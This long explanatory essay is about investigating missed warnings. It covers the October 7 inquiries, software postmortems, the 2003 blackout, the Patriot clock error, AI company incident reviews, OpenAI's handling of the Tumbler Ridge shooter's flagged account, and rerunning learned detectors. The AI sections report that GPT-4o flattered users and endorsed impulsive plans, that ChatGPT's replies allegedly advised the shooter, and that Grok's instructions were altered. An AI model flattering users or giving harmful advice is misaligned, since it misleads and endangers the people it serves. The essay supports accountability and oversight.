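The army's own inquiries have drawn the opposite complaint, that they blamed people too low in the ranks. Yehoshua reports in *October 7 was not an accident* that Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200 on October 7, told 600 fellow commanders that the army had not asked how its failings had spread, and that when it fails "it's only the lower ranks who are to blame". Sariel had accepted responsibility and resigned, but he was not a neutral critic. He argued that Hamas would have called off the attack if the army had moved tanks to the border and launched drones that night, which would put the decisive mistake outside his own unit.

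Most of the political fight is over who appoints the investigators. The president of the Supreme Court chooses the members of a state commission of inquiry, Israel's most powerful kind, who can make recommendations about individuals and compel witnesses to testify. Prime Minister Netanyahu, whose government was in a long dispute with the judiciary, opposed putting judicial officials in charge. His coalition instead proposed a six-member committee, and its bill passed a first reading in July 2026 (Ettinger, 2026, *Oct. 7 political inquiry bill passes first reading as opposition boycotts*). Parliament would have tried to appoint the members with 80 of its 120 votes, but the committee could have worked with as few as three members (The Jerusalem Post, *Oct. 7 alternative inquiry bill will reach first reading Monday*). Later that month the government told the High Court that there would be no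 inquiry before the October election. Opposition politicians and bereaved families accused Netanyahu of a whitewash (Jaffa, 2026, *No October 7 inquiry before elections, Israeli government tells High Court*).

The election changed the majority, and on November 25, 2026, the new parliament voted 65–50 in a preliminary reading for a five-member state commission, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset advances bill to establish state commission of inquiry into Oct. 7*. The bill must pass three more readings. The commission would cover August 2014 to January 2026. Gadi Eisenkot, whose party sponsored the bill and who is trying to form the next government, was the army's chief of staff from 2015 to 2019. The commission could therefore examine his decisions as well as Netanyahu's, which is a good reason for neither of them to control the appointments.

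An independently appointed inquiry won't necessarily hold political leaders responsible. The Agranat Commission, a state commission under the president of the Supreme Court, recommended removing the chief of staff and the head of military intelligence but cleared the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, of direct responsibility. Protests followed, and Prime Minister Golda Meir resigned within days of the commission's first report.

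Meanwhile the evidence is getting older. The bill would require an interim report within a year of the commission's establishment, according to Al-Monitor's *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu* (2026), so the report may not appear until four years after the attack. Written records can survive that long if somebody keeps them, but Fischhoff's experiments found that people's memories of what they predicted shift once they know the outcome. In 1944 the US Navy assigned Admiral Thomas Hart to record testimony about Pearl Harbor before witnesses died or went out of reach on dangerous assignments. Hart did not have to decide who was to blame, so he could begin before anyone had settled who should judge Kimmel. Israel could also record testimony before parliament agrees on a commission.

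## What do reviews of software failures add?

A software company that breaks its own service may publish an explanation within days, while Israel may wait four years for a report on the October 7 attack. The company's engineers write the explanation themselves, in a format called a postmortem. AI companies now use the same format to explain why they failed to notice problems in their models.

### How a postmortem works

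Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, what people did to resolve it, its root causes, and the follow-up work to stop it happening again. Google's teams commonly write one after an outage that users notice or a loss of data. They also write one after a monitoring failure, which usually means a person had to find the problem manually. A missed warning can therefore get its own review even if it did little harm.

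The timeline is the central part of a software failure review. Suppose a software update at 9:00 stops the flood service from receiving gauge readings. A forecaster notices at 14:00, and engineers undo the update by 14:20. The repair took 20 minutes, but the detection gap, the time from the start of the fault until someone noticed it, was five hours. If the review dealt only with the bad update, the service would be just as likely to go without readings for five hours after the next bad update.

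*Software Engineering at Google* (2017) adds a section on what worked and what didn't, and a list of action items, preferably assigned to specific people. Lunney, Lueder and Beyer (2017), in *Postmortem Action Items*, recommend wording each item so that everyone can tell when it is finished, for example by replacing "investigate monitoring" with a request for an alert whenever more than 1% of requests fail. They also warn against adding an alarm for the exact signal that would have caught the last failure, because the next one will probably look different.

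A postmortem is "blameless" if it assumes that everyone meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. The reason, as with no-fault safety boards, is that people who expect punishment hide what they know.

Microsoft's *Common traps to avoid* goes further and tells reviewers to avoid counterfactual statements, such as those containing "could have" or "failed to". It gives "The monitoring system failed to detect the problem" as a bad example. The advice discourages idle speculation, but taken literally it rules out the but-for test and leaves reviewers hardly able to report a miss.

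Microsoft's own favourite story also depends on a counterfactual. Pilots of B-17 bombers kept having the same accident after landing, and investigators blamed pilot error. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the switches for the landing gear and the wing flaps were close together and worked identically. He glued a small rubber wheel to one and a flap-shaped piece to the other, and the accidents stopped, which is good evidence that they would not have happened with different switches. Reviewers should avoid untested counterfactuals, but they need tested ones like this.

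### Cook's argument against the root cause

Many postmortems have a heading for the root cause. OpenAI (2026) used one in its write-up of a July 25 outage that followed an incompatible configuration update.

In *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), the physician Richard Cook argued that hospitals, power grids and similar systems have so many defences that a single failure cannot cause a catastrophe. Several small failures have to combine, each necessary but sufficient only together. He therefore thought it was a mistake to pick one as the root cause, and that doing so reflects a social need to blame something specific, not a technical understanding of the accident. Kitchen Soap's *Each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012) applied the argument to computer outages, and it has since become common in the field. O'Reilly's *Broken Incentives and Initiatives*, a chapter on post-incident reviews,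 finds "little to no real value in isolating a single cause".

Cook is right that an accident usually has many causes, as the but-for test also shows. But the claim that each failure is necessary holds only if the defences back each other up. In an overdetermined miss, such as the one with the dead gauge and the sleeping forecaster, neither failure was necessary. Cook's claim can therefore make reviewers too optimistic, because it implies that any single repair would have prevented the accident.

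Having many causes also doesn't make them equally useful to fix. A company with money for one repair still has to choose.

Cook also thought that an identical accident was very unlikely, because a system's hidden faults keep changing, and that fixes aimed at the last accident mostly add complexity. Enbridge's control room is a counterexample to the first claim, or close to one, because its staff mistook a leak for column separation in both 1991 and 2010.

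### Do the fixes get done?

Critics complain that postmortems often change nothing. Lunney and colleagues at Google, who reviewed thousands of postmortems, partly agree. They report that the most common shortcoming is a lack of follow-up. Engineers closed urgent items faster on average, but among the items still open, those with the second-highest of four priorities had been open almost as long as those with the lowest. Once an urgent repair is delayed, its priority seems to do little to get it finished. Some companies set deadlines for this reason. PagerDuty's *Accountability* allows 15 days for the work needed to prevent a repeat of the most serious incidents.

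*Learning From Lessons Learned* (Sillito and Pope, 2024) examined 13 published incident reports from companies such as GitHub and Cloudflare. The reports listed 50 lessons, of which 29 had a planned action. The companies may have recorded other actions elsewhere, so 29 is a minimum. The paper also describes a team whose configuration change had caused a failure affecting millions of users. Over lunch, the engineers designed a tool to make such changes safer. One of them sent the design to management, but five years later nobody had started building it.

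In *Learning From Software Failures*, Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten engineers at a national space research center, all of whom had met the same kinds of problem repeatedly. The most senior said that failures "are made again and again". The center had no formal process for learning from failures, so the interviews mostly show what happens without one and are weak evidence against postmortems. Google describes an outage that did much less damage than a similar one three years earlier because engineers had completed the action items from the earlier outage, but companies tend to pick their successes for a handbook. None of these sources compares similar teams with and without postmortems, so the number of failures that postmortems prevent is unknown.

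Completing the action items can also be the wrong goal. An article from the computing association USENIX gives the example of rock fishing in Australia, where the government required life jackets to reduce drownings. Researchers who worked with 28 experienced fishers concluded that the rule was unlikely to help much. The fishers mainly tried to avoid falling in, by wearing cleats and not running from large waves. A review that counted completed actions would have recorded the life jackets as a success. The fishers also overlooked some risks. Among those who drowned while fishing alone, experienced fishers outnumbered beginners.

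### The alarms that stopped in Akron

On August 14, 2003, about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario lost power. The final report of the U.S.–Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) traces the start of the blackout to Ohio, where the company FirstEnergy ran part of the grid from a control room in Akron.

Shortly after 2:14 p.m., the control room's alarm program stalled and stopped producing alarms, but gave the operators no sign of this. The server running it failed at 2:41, and a backup took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff restarted the equipment but did not check with the operators that the alarms were working again.

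Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines touched trees and shut off. People at other organizations phoned about signs of trouble, but the operators' own screens showed nothing unusual. No operator told the computer staff that the alarms were broken until about 3:42. Another major line failed at 4:06, and within minutes the blackout had spread far beyond Ohio.

Metro's engineers had designed their track circuits so that most faults would look like danger, but when FirstEnergy's alarm program failed, it looked as if there were no problems to report. One remedy is to have the program send a regular "still running" signal to a separate device, which sounds an alarm when the signal stops.

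The program stalled because two processes changed the same data at the same moment, a fault called a race condition. This corrupted the data and sent the program into an endless loop. Kevin Poulsen's 2004 article for SecurityFocus, *Tracking the Blackout Bug*, describes how engineers at General Electric, which made the software, spent weeks searching the code and reproduced the fault by slowing parts of the system.

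Reproducing the fault explained why the alarms were silent, but not the whole blackout. The Task Force thought that cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have stopped the failure from spreading. With working alarms, the operators would have had about an hour to decide whether to black out parts of both cities on purpose.

The Task Force named four groups of causes. FirstEnergy did not understand the weaknesses of its grid, its operators did not know what was happening, and it had let trees grow too close to its lines. The regional organizations that should have helped it diagnose the problem did not do so effectively. One of them had a monitoring tool that was out of action for most of the afternoon, partly because an analyst had switched off its automatic mode to fix a problem and forgot to switch it back on. That tool and FirstEnergy's alarms could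 have backed each other up, so Cook's account fits this part of the case well.

### A third of a second at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the area, a radar with defensive missiles, never fired. In its 1992 report *Patriot Missile Defense*, the US General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, traced the failure to the system's clock.

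When the radar detected a possible Scud, the software predicted where a real one would be a moment later, then checked only a window around that point. If it found something there, it began tracking; otherwise, it treated the detection as false.

The prediction depended on the time, which the computer stored as the number of tenths of a second since someone had switched it on. To get seconds, it multiplied by 0.1. Binary arithmetic cannot write 0.1 exactly, just as decimal arithmetic cannot write one-third exactly. The computer cut the number off to fit 24 bits, which made it too small by about 0.000000095. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, so the count had reached

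100 × 60 × 60 × 10 = 3,600,000,

and the error was

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. The GAO calculated that the window had shifted by 687 metres, so the radar looked in the wrong place and found nothing.

The prediction uses the difference between two times, so if both are wrong by nearly the same amount, the errors almost cancel. Robert Skeel, a computer scientist, explained in *SIAM News* in 1992 why they did not cancel here. Programmers had introduced a more accurate conversion in some parts of the software but not in others, so the system was comparing a more accurate time with a less accurate one, and an error that had been almost harmless became dangerous.

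On February 11, the Army received Israeli data showing that the window shifted by 20% after eight hours of running. It released software that fully corrected the problem on February 16. On February 21, it warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the window, but didn't say how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

Any of three changes would have kept the window in place, which complicates the verdict. The programmers could have converted the time properly, the Army could have delivered the software two days sooner, or the Army's message could have told crews to restart the system every eight hours. Restarting took only about a minute and reset the clock to zero. All three omissions pass the but-for test, which doesn't rank them.

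The fault began as a mistake in a system designed to run for a few hours at a time, but after February 11 the Army knew it was dangerous and had to protect its crews until the corrected software arrived. Releasing that software within five days was quick, and the slow delivery is hard to criticize without knowing what else needed transport in the war. The vague message is easier to criticize, because the Israeli data had given the Army reason to know that eight hours mattered, and the Army could easily have included that number. An investigator who looked only at the arithmetic error would have missed the decision about what the message said, which was the easiest one to get right.

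It is less certain that a correct clock would have saved the soldiers. The GAO later reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war and found the strongest evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of engagements. The clock error is a much better explanation for the battery's failure to fire than for the deaths.

### When an AI company's tests look good

The failures at Akron and Dhahran came from faults that engineers could find in the code. AI companies also have to explain failures in which their tests ran correctly but measured the wrong thing.

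In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's standard tests generally looked good and that a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they didn't specifically identify flattery, and no test before release measured it. OpenAI released the update anyway, began restoring the old version within days, and later called the decision to release it "the wrong call".

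Willison (2025), commenting on the review, thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting the numbers over the testers. In warning-chain terms, this is organizational filtering of a faint human warning. But the company also lacked information, because a trial that measures whether users like an answer tends to count flattery as a success. Adding more users would not have helped.

OpenAI doesn't say how often testers feel that something is slightly off about an update that turns out fine. If they feel this about most updates, ignoring them this time was less obviously a mistake. The company has promised to let such concerns block a release even when the numbers look good, which could hold back many good updates if false alarms are common.

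Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs that made its AI model Claude give worse answers in August and September 2025. One bug sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its evaluations had not shown the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

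Another of the bugs resembles the Patriot's incomplete repair. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a fault in how Claude picks its next word. In August 2025, they fixed what they believed was the underlying cause and removed the workaround, which had also been masking a deeper bug. That bug then began to affect users.

Seven months later, Anthropic published a fuller review. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes that made its programming tool worse in spring 2026:

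| Change | In place | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long Claude reasons | March 4 – April 7 | Faster but less capable answers |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 – April 10 | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, so Claude seemed forgetful |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 – April 20 | Worse code |

As in 2025, the evaluations did not reproduce the problem at first. The company had promised more sensitive evaluations that year, but the 2026 review doesn't mention whether it had delivered them. The 2025 bugs were in the servers and the 2026 faults were in the product built on top of them, so the repeated miss doesn't prove that the company broke its promise.

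The 2026 investigators tested some counterfactuals. They removed lines from Claude's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. Human and automated reviewers had passed the code containing the deletion bug, and the investigators gave that code to two versions of Claude. The newer one, Opus 4.7, found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code, and the older one didn't. This result supports using the newer model for future reviews, but it is poor evidence that the original reviewers were careless, because Anthropic had fixed the bug before it released Opus 4.7 on April 16.

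OpenAI has also traced its models' excessive mentions of goblins to their training. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a "Nerdy" personality that users could select produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. In training, the score meant to encourage that personality favoured answers with goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets checked, and the habit then spread to answers without the personality. The next model, GPT-5.5, had started training before anyone found the cause, so when employees noticed the habit while testing the model in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the company added an instruction to suppress it.

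### Investigating oneself

These reviews are fast. OpenAI published its full account of the flattering update a week after the release, and Anthropic published its 2026 review three days after the last fix. The blackout's Task Force took eight months. Companies can work quickly because they have the logs and can often rerun the failed system with one thing changed. Accident boards can seldom do either so soon.

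But the company also decides when an investigation starts and what the public learns. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) complains that users waited seven weeks for an explanation and meanwhile assumed the problem was on their end. Fortune reported that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints.

A company can also decide that an event doesn't need a public review yet. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about one incident for weeks and kept it hidden while dealing with another. A spokesperson denied that the company's lawyers had discouraged an investigation. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by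 its models. Written rules make it easier for outsiders to notice a missing report, but OpenAI still investigates the incidents itself.

Blameless reviews also tend to pass over senior decisions. Assuming that everyone did the right thing with the information they had sensibly protects an engineer working at four in the morning. But when reviewers assume the same of an executive, they skip the question of why the executive didn't have better information. Lunney and colleagues describe senior leaders as making sure that others finish their action items, but not as people whose own choices a review might examine. In its account of the flattering update, OpenAI says "we decided to launch the model" but not who had the authority to delay the launch or whether there was a deadline.

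A review can describe such a decision without accusing anyone. Anthropic comes fairly close in its account of changing Claude's default reasoning. It explains what its tests had shown and why it chose speed, and it calls the choice "the wrong tradeoff". Users complained soon after the change, and the company first tried to make the setting easier to find. An outside investigator would also have asked who chose to do that instead of reversing the change, and what they knew about the complaints at the time.

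## How does the analysis apply to OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting?

The flattery in ChatGPT and the bugs in Claude were product faults. In June 2025, OpenAI had to decide how to respond to a warning about one of its users, and its decision has since led to dozens of lawsuits.

OpenAI's abuse-detection system had flagged a ChatGPT account for "furtherance of violent activities". According to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026), the company considered reporting the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). It banned the account but did not refer it, because it decided that the case did not meet its standard of an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. Eight months later, on February 10, 2026, the 18-year-old user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town of 2,700 in British Columbia. The victims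 were the shooter's mother and 11-year-old brother, and five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, according to The New York Times (2026). The shooter also died. OpenAI found only after the shooting that the shooter had used a second account.

### Where the warning stopped

Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's role comes from the company, people suing it, or reporters citing unnamed sources.

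| Link | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The automated system flagged the first account | OpenAI |
| Review | Staff examined the account and considered a referral | OpenAI |
| Review | Some staff urged a report to the police | Press reports and lawsuits |
| Decision | The case fell short of the threshold | OpenAI |
| Decision | Public-relations executives overrode the safety team | Lawsuits; OpenAI disputes it |
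| Ban | The shooter used a second account, which OpenAI missed | OpenAI |
| Ban | The shooter continued the same conversations there | Lawsuits |
| Police | OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the attack | OpenAI and the RCMP |

The complaints are court documents that contain only one side's allegations. *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, September 2026) reported that no court had tested the claims.

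The detector flagged the first account and people reviewed it, but the warning did not leave the company. Mother Jones (2026) reports that staff debated whether to tell the police and company leaders decided the case did not meet the threshold. If some of the staff did urge a report, this was organizational filtering.

It is less clear why the leaders decided as they did. The staff may have accepted that the case fell short of the rule and asked for an exception, or they may have thought it met the rule. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the September lawsuits allege that executives responsible for public relations overrode the safety team's recommendation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the plaintiffs' lawyer was making false claims about people who had not been involved. The remedy depends on the reason. A looser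 rule would help if the old one kept the staff from acting, but it would do little to stop executives from overruling the people who apply it.

The ban also failed to keep the shooter from using a second account. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the company has a system for detecting banned users who return. The system missed the second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's name became public. According to Edelson PC (2026), a law firm representing the families, the complaints allege that the shooter continued the same conversations on that account and that OpenAI again did nothing.

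If that is right, the second account could have given a more recent warning than the first. But even if OpenAI had found it, reviewers applying the June rule might have banned it, like the first, without telling the police. The second miss may therefore be overdetermined, meaning that weak detection and a high threshold were each enough to keep the police from hearing about the account.

A ban also does nothing about the danger outside the product. It enforces the company's terms of use, and it may leave the company unable to monitor the person it was worried about.

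### Would a report have prevented the attack?

British Columbia's government says that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). As in the report on Camp Mystic, "could have" is easier to defend than "would have".

The decision not to refer the account clearly passes the but-for test for one result, which is that the police did not get OpenAI's warning. The deaths are harder. To prevent them, the RCMP would have had to take the report seriously, find legal grounds to act and do something effective, and the effect would have had to last eight months. If each of those four steps had an 80% chance, the chance of all four would be

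0.8<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.41,

which is less than the "more likely than not" that an American civil court normally requires. However, a report might have helped in more than one way. Police might have removed guns from the home, or a health service might have resumed treatment. Two independent routes with a 41% chance each would give a 65% chance that at least one worked. These figures are invented, but they show how a claim that sounds plausible at every step can end up on either side of one-half.

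Canadian police had some legal powers they might have used. The Criminal Code lets them ask a court for a warrant to seize guns when it is unsafe for someone to have them. British Columbia's Mental Health Act lets them take someone for a medical examination if that person appears to have a mental disorder and is acting in a way likely to endanger themselves or others. Whether the chats would have justified either step depends on what they contained and what else officers could have learned. A conversation several weeks old would probably justify a visit more easily than a detention.

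The authorities already knew the shooter. Mother Jones reports a history of involuntary hospitalization and a police visit in 2023 after the shooter started a fire at home. Police had also taken guns from the home and later returned them.

This history supports both sides. An officer who knew of the earlier incidents, which OpenAI's reviewers presumably could not see, could have taken the company's report more seriously. But the police and health services had already dealt with this person in a crisis, and the guns had been returned, so another report might have changed nothing.

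Authorities said the guns that police had returned were not the ones used in the attack. The New York Times reports that the shooter took two guns from the home on the day of the attack. A search in the summer of 2025 could have removed those two guns only if they were already in the home.

Global News' *Tumbler Ridge documents reveal school shooter was ‘obsessed’ with guns* draws on documents that media outlets fought to make public. An obsession with guns would make seizing them easier to justify, but it matters here only if someone with the power to act knew about it before February or would have learned of it by following up a report. Investigators usually learn far more after a shooting than an officer could have learned from a visit beforehand.

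### A danger without a date

OpenAI had reasons for setting a high threshold. It said it had to weigh the risk of violence against users' privacy. It also wanted to avoid distressing people and their families by involving the police unnecessarily, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mother Jones cites. Michael German, a former FBI agent, told the magazine that this kind of monitoring "produces lots of false alarms" and that police have often mishandled the reports. ChatGPT had more than 800 million users, so wrongly referring one in 100,000 to the police would affect more than 8,000 people.

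These reasons support a high threshold, but not necessarily this one. OpenAI's rule required a credible and imminent risk. Someone planning violence months ahead can pose a clearly credible risk that isn't yet imminent. The attack came eight months after the ban, so the reviewers may have been right that nothing was imminent in June. If so, the rule would have prevented a warning even when applied correctly. Israeli commanders had a similar problem with Jericho Wall, which gave no date for an attack.

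A less drastic response might have suited a danger with no known date. Mother Jones describes threat assessment teams, in which people with mental-health and police expertise gather more information before deciding how to intervene. Asking such a team to look into a case requires less evidence than sending armed officers to someone's home, because a mistake does less harm.

OpenAI has since changed how it applies the rule. In a letter dated February 26, 2026, O'Leary wrote that the criteria are now more flexible, because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new protocol, OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025 "if it were discovered today". *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which OpenAI published two months later, still sets the standard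 at an "imminent and credible" risk, so the main change is in how much evidence reviewers need to call a risk imminent.

O'Leary's statement is good evidence that the old criteria blocked the report, but much weaker evidence that the June decision was unreasonable. Whoever applied the new criteria to the account knew what its owner had done, and OpenAI was under heavy political pressure to say it would act differently.

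A review requested by the Canadian government would provide a better test. In March, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year for possible referral to the RCMP, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). Engadget did not know whether the company had agreed when it published *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols* (2026). The review would show how many other accounts looked as worrying as this one. The old threshold would be hard to defend if there were ten, but if there were 50,000, the police could not have followed them all up, and OpenAI would have needed some way of choosing among them.

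O'Leary also wrote in the letter that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which suggests that the work started before the attack. New criteria catch an old case only if someone reviews it again. An investigator should therefore ask when the criteria became broad enough to cover the June account, and whether anyone then rechecked already banned accounts.

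### Who had a duty to report?

A missed warning is an omission, so calling it a cause requires some norm about who should have acted. If OpenAI's account is accurate, its staff followed the company's own norm. Giansante (2026) argues in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* that the deeper failure was Parliament's, because no clear legal framework required AI companies to report dangerous behaviour. By contrast, banks must report transactions linked to money laundering, and health professionals have reporting duties when a patient poses a serious threat.

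The comparison with health professionals is imperfect because they know their patients, while OpenAI sees only what someone types. Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, also raises an objection of principle, asking how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has accepted some responsibility. In an April letter to the town, published in the local newspaper Tumbler RidgeLines (Fortune, 2026), Altman said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026). By apologizing, Altman conceded that OpenAI should have called the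 police, but this doesn't settle whether a call would have saved anyone.

### Two courts, two halves of the evidence

The mother of an injured 12-year-old girl filed the first lawsuit in British Columbia's Supreme Court, according to CBC News' *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI*. In April, victims' families filed seven suits in California, OpenAI's home state. iPhone in Canada's *Tumbler Ridge Families Sue OpenAI in California Over Shooter Warnings* (2026) explains that British Columbia bars the estates of murdered children from suing for damages and caps awards for pain and suffering at about C$470,000.

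Thirty more plaintiffs, including students and school staff, sued in early September, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, while Kwon said the company would "continue to engage in good faith".

The province had been preparing its own case since at least July. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the province filed in California on September 21, and that its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history. Lee, who wrote a commentary on the province's case, calls failure to warn "a real theory, and a difficult one".

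Days earlier, OpenAI had asked the US court to dismiss the victims' lawsuits. It argued that the cases belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools, and because the witnesses and records are there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

OpenAI has a financial interest in that argument because of the limits on damages, and the argument also draws attention to other institutions' failures. But it is partly right about the evidence. The records of what the police and health services knew are in Canada, while many of the people who made OpenAI's decision probably work in California. A court in either place may therefore find one half of the causal question easier to investigate than the other. The Pearl Harbor inquiries that did not use the decoded messages in full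 were limited in a similar way.

The California suits make a second causal claim. One alleges that the model GPT-4o "played a crucial role" in the events, according to Michigan Public (2026). If so, ChatGPT was part of the hazard as well as the place where OpenAI detected it. Some of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT are now public, and *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes from ChatGPT's replies.

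Excerpts published after an attack can show that the model behaved badly, but not how the account looked to reviewers in June 2025. To judge the reviewers fairly, an investigator would need everything they saw and a sample of other flagged accounts. To judge the model's influence, the investigator would need to ask whether the shooter would have carried out the attack without the model. A safer reply from ChatGPT might have made a difference even if a report to the police would not, and the reverse is also possible.

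Several causal questions remain open:

- Did the reviewers think the first account met OpenAI's rule, and who decided that it did not?
- How many similar accounts did the company ban without telling the police, and what did their owners go on to do?
- Would the second account have met the threshold in force when the shooter was using it?
- What would the RCMP have done with a report, and were the two guns already in the home?
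- Did ChatGPT's replies make the attack more likely?

A settlement could end the lawsuits without a ruling on any of their claims. A coroner's inquest or public inquiry in British Columbia would be well placed to examine the police and health services, but might have difficulty compelling OpenAI's staff in California to testify.

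## What changes when the detector is a learned model?

OpenAI's software flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account and missed the second. To explain such a miss, an investigator would normally ask whether the software did what its designers specified. The Patriot's software at Dhahran did not, because its clock was supposed to give the right time and didn't. The question is harder to answer for a learned detector, a warning component whose behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules.

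### A miss within the specification

Developers build a learned detector by collecting examples, labeling them, and adjusting the model until its answers mostly match the labels. They don't write down what it should do with every possible input. Any specification is usually a target for many cases together, such as catching 90% of threats. A detector that misses ten threats in a hundred meets that target, so none of the ten misses violates the specification.

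An investigator can still say that the detector gave the wrong answer, but that is true of every miss. Du and Chen prove a related limit for an auditor who judges each component only by the record of what it received and did. If a component can follow all its rules and still be wrong, no standard can both clear every component that followed the rules and catch every wrong output that led to harm. A standard that did both would have to solve the component's task itself.

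Even the developer may not know why a model behaves as it does. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that OpenAI could offer only a hypothesis for why GPT-4o flattered users, which was that several training changes had each looked beneficial but did harm in combination. The cause may also lie outside the model. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that worn-out processors can make a model produce gibberish, and that bad settings, code defects and misuse can also cause unexpected output.

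Investigators can still examine what people decided. If a company trained and tested a detector on English messages and then used it on French ones, that choice may have been careless, but it didn't necessarily cause this miss. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for diagnosing failures of customer-service software, warns that a lack of similar training examples does not by itself explain a model's error. The investigator needs a way to test whether the change of language caused the miss.

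### Getting the same detector back

The obvious test is to run the detector again, as the FAA's technical center did with Guam's altitude software. If the detector is a language model, the second run may give a different answer, because these models usually choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely word.

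Answers can vary even at temperature zero, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them can change the result. If a computer that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, it rounds to 100 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process many users' requests in batches, and that the size of a batch can change the order of the additions. Whether a message near the threshold gets flagged might therefore depend on how busy the server was. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), researchers have seen accuracy on the same tests vary by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

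Engineers can remove this variation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, got identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a small model by fixing the order of the arithmetic, which reduced throughput by about 61.5%. That is a large loss for a service with millions of users, but an investigator who needs only a few hundred runs could easily accept it.

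A more serious problem is that the detector may no longer exist. A company can change how a hosted model behaves without telling the customers who depend on it, and without changing the model itself. Ezell and colleagues recount that in May 2025 someone altered the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok, which then brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The same published model can also perform differently at different hosting companies, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). Preserving the detector therefore means preserving its instructions, threshold, tools and server settings as well as the model.

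If the current version of the detector flags the missed case, that would not show that the old version could have flagged it, because the developers may have trained the current version on that case.

### Two hundred reruns

If an investigator has the preserved detector, counterfactual replay can turn the variation between runs into a measurement. The procedure has five steps:

1. Restore the detector and the exact input it received, including any earlier messages it could see.
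2. Decide in advance what counts as a flag and how many runs to make.
3. Run the unchanged detector on the original input to get a baseline.
4. Change one element, keep the rest fixed, and run it again.
5. Work out what people would have done with the flags.

Suppose the unchanged detector runs on the input 200 times and flags it 60 times. The rate is 30%, and the Wilson method, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 37%.

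The investigator can now say that a miss was the likelier result with this detector and this input, but that it wasn't inevitable. The investigator can't say that the detector malfunctioned that night, since it behaves the same way in most reruns. Other results would have pointed elsewhere:

| Flags in 200 runs | 95% interval | What to examine next |
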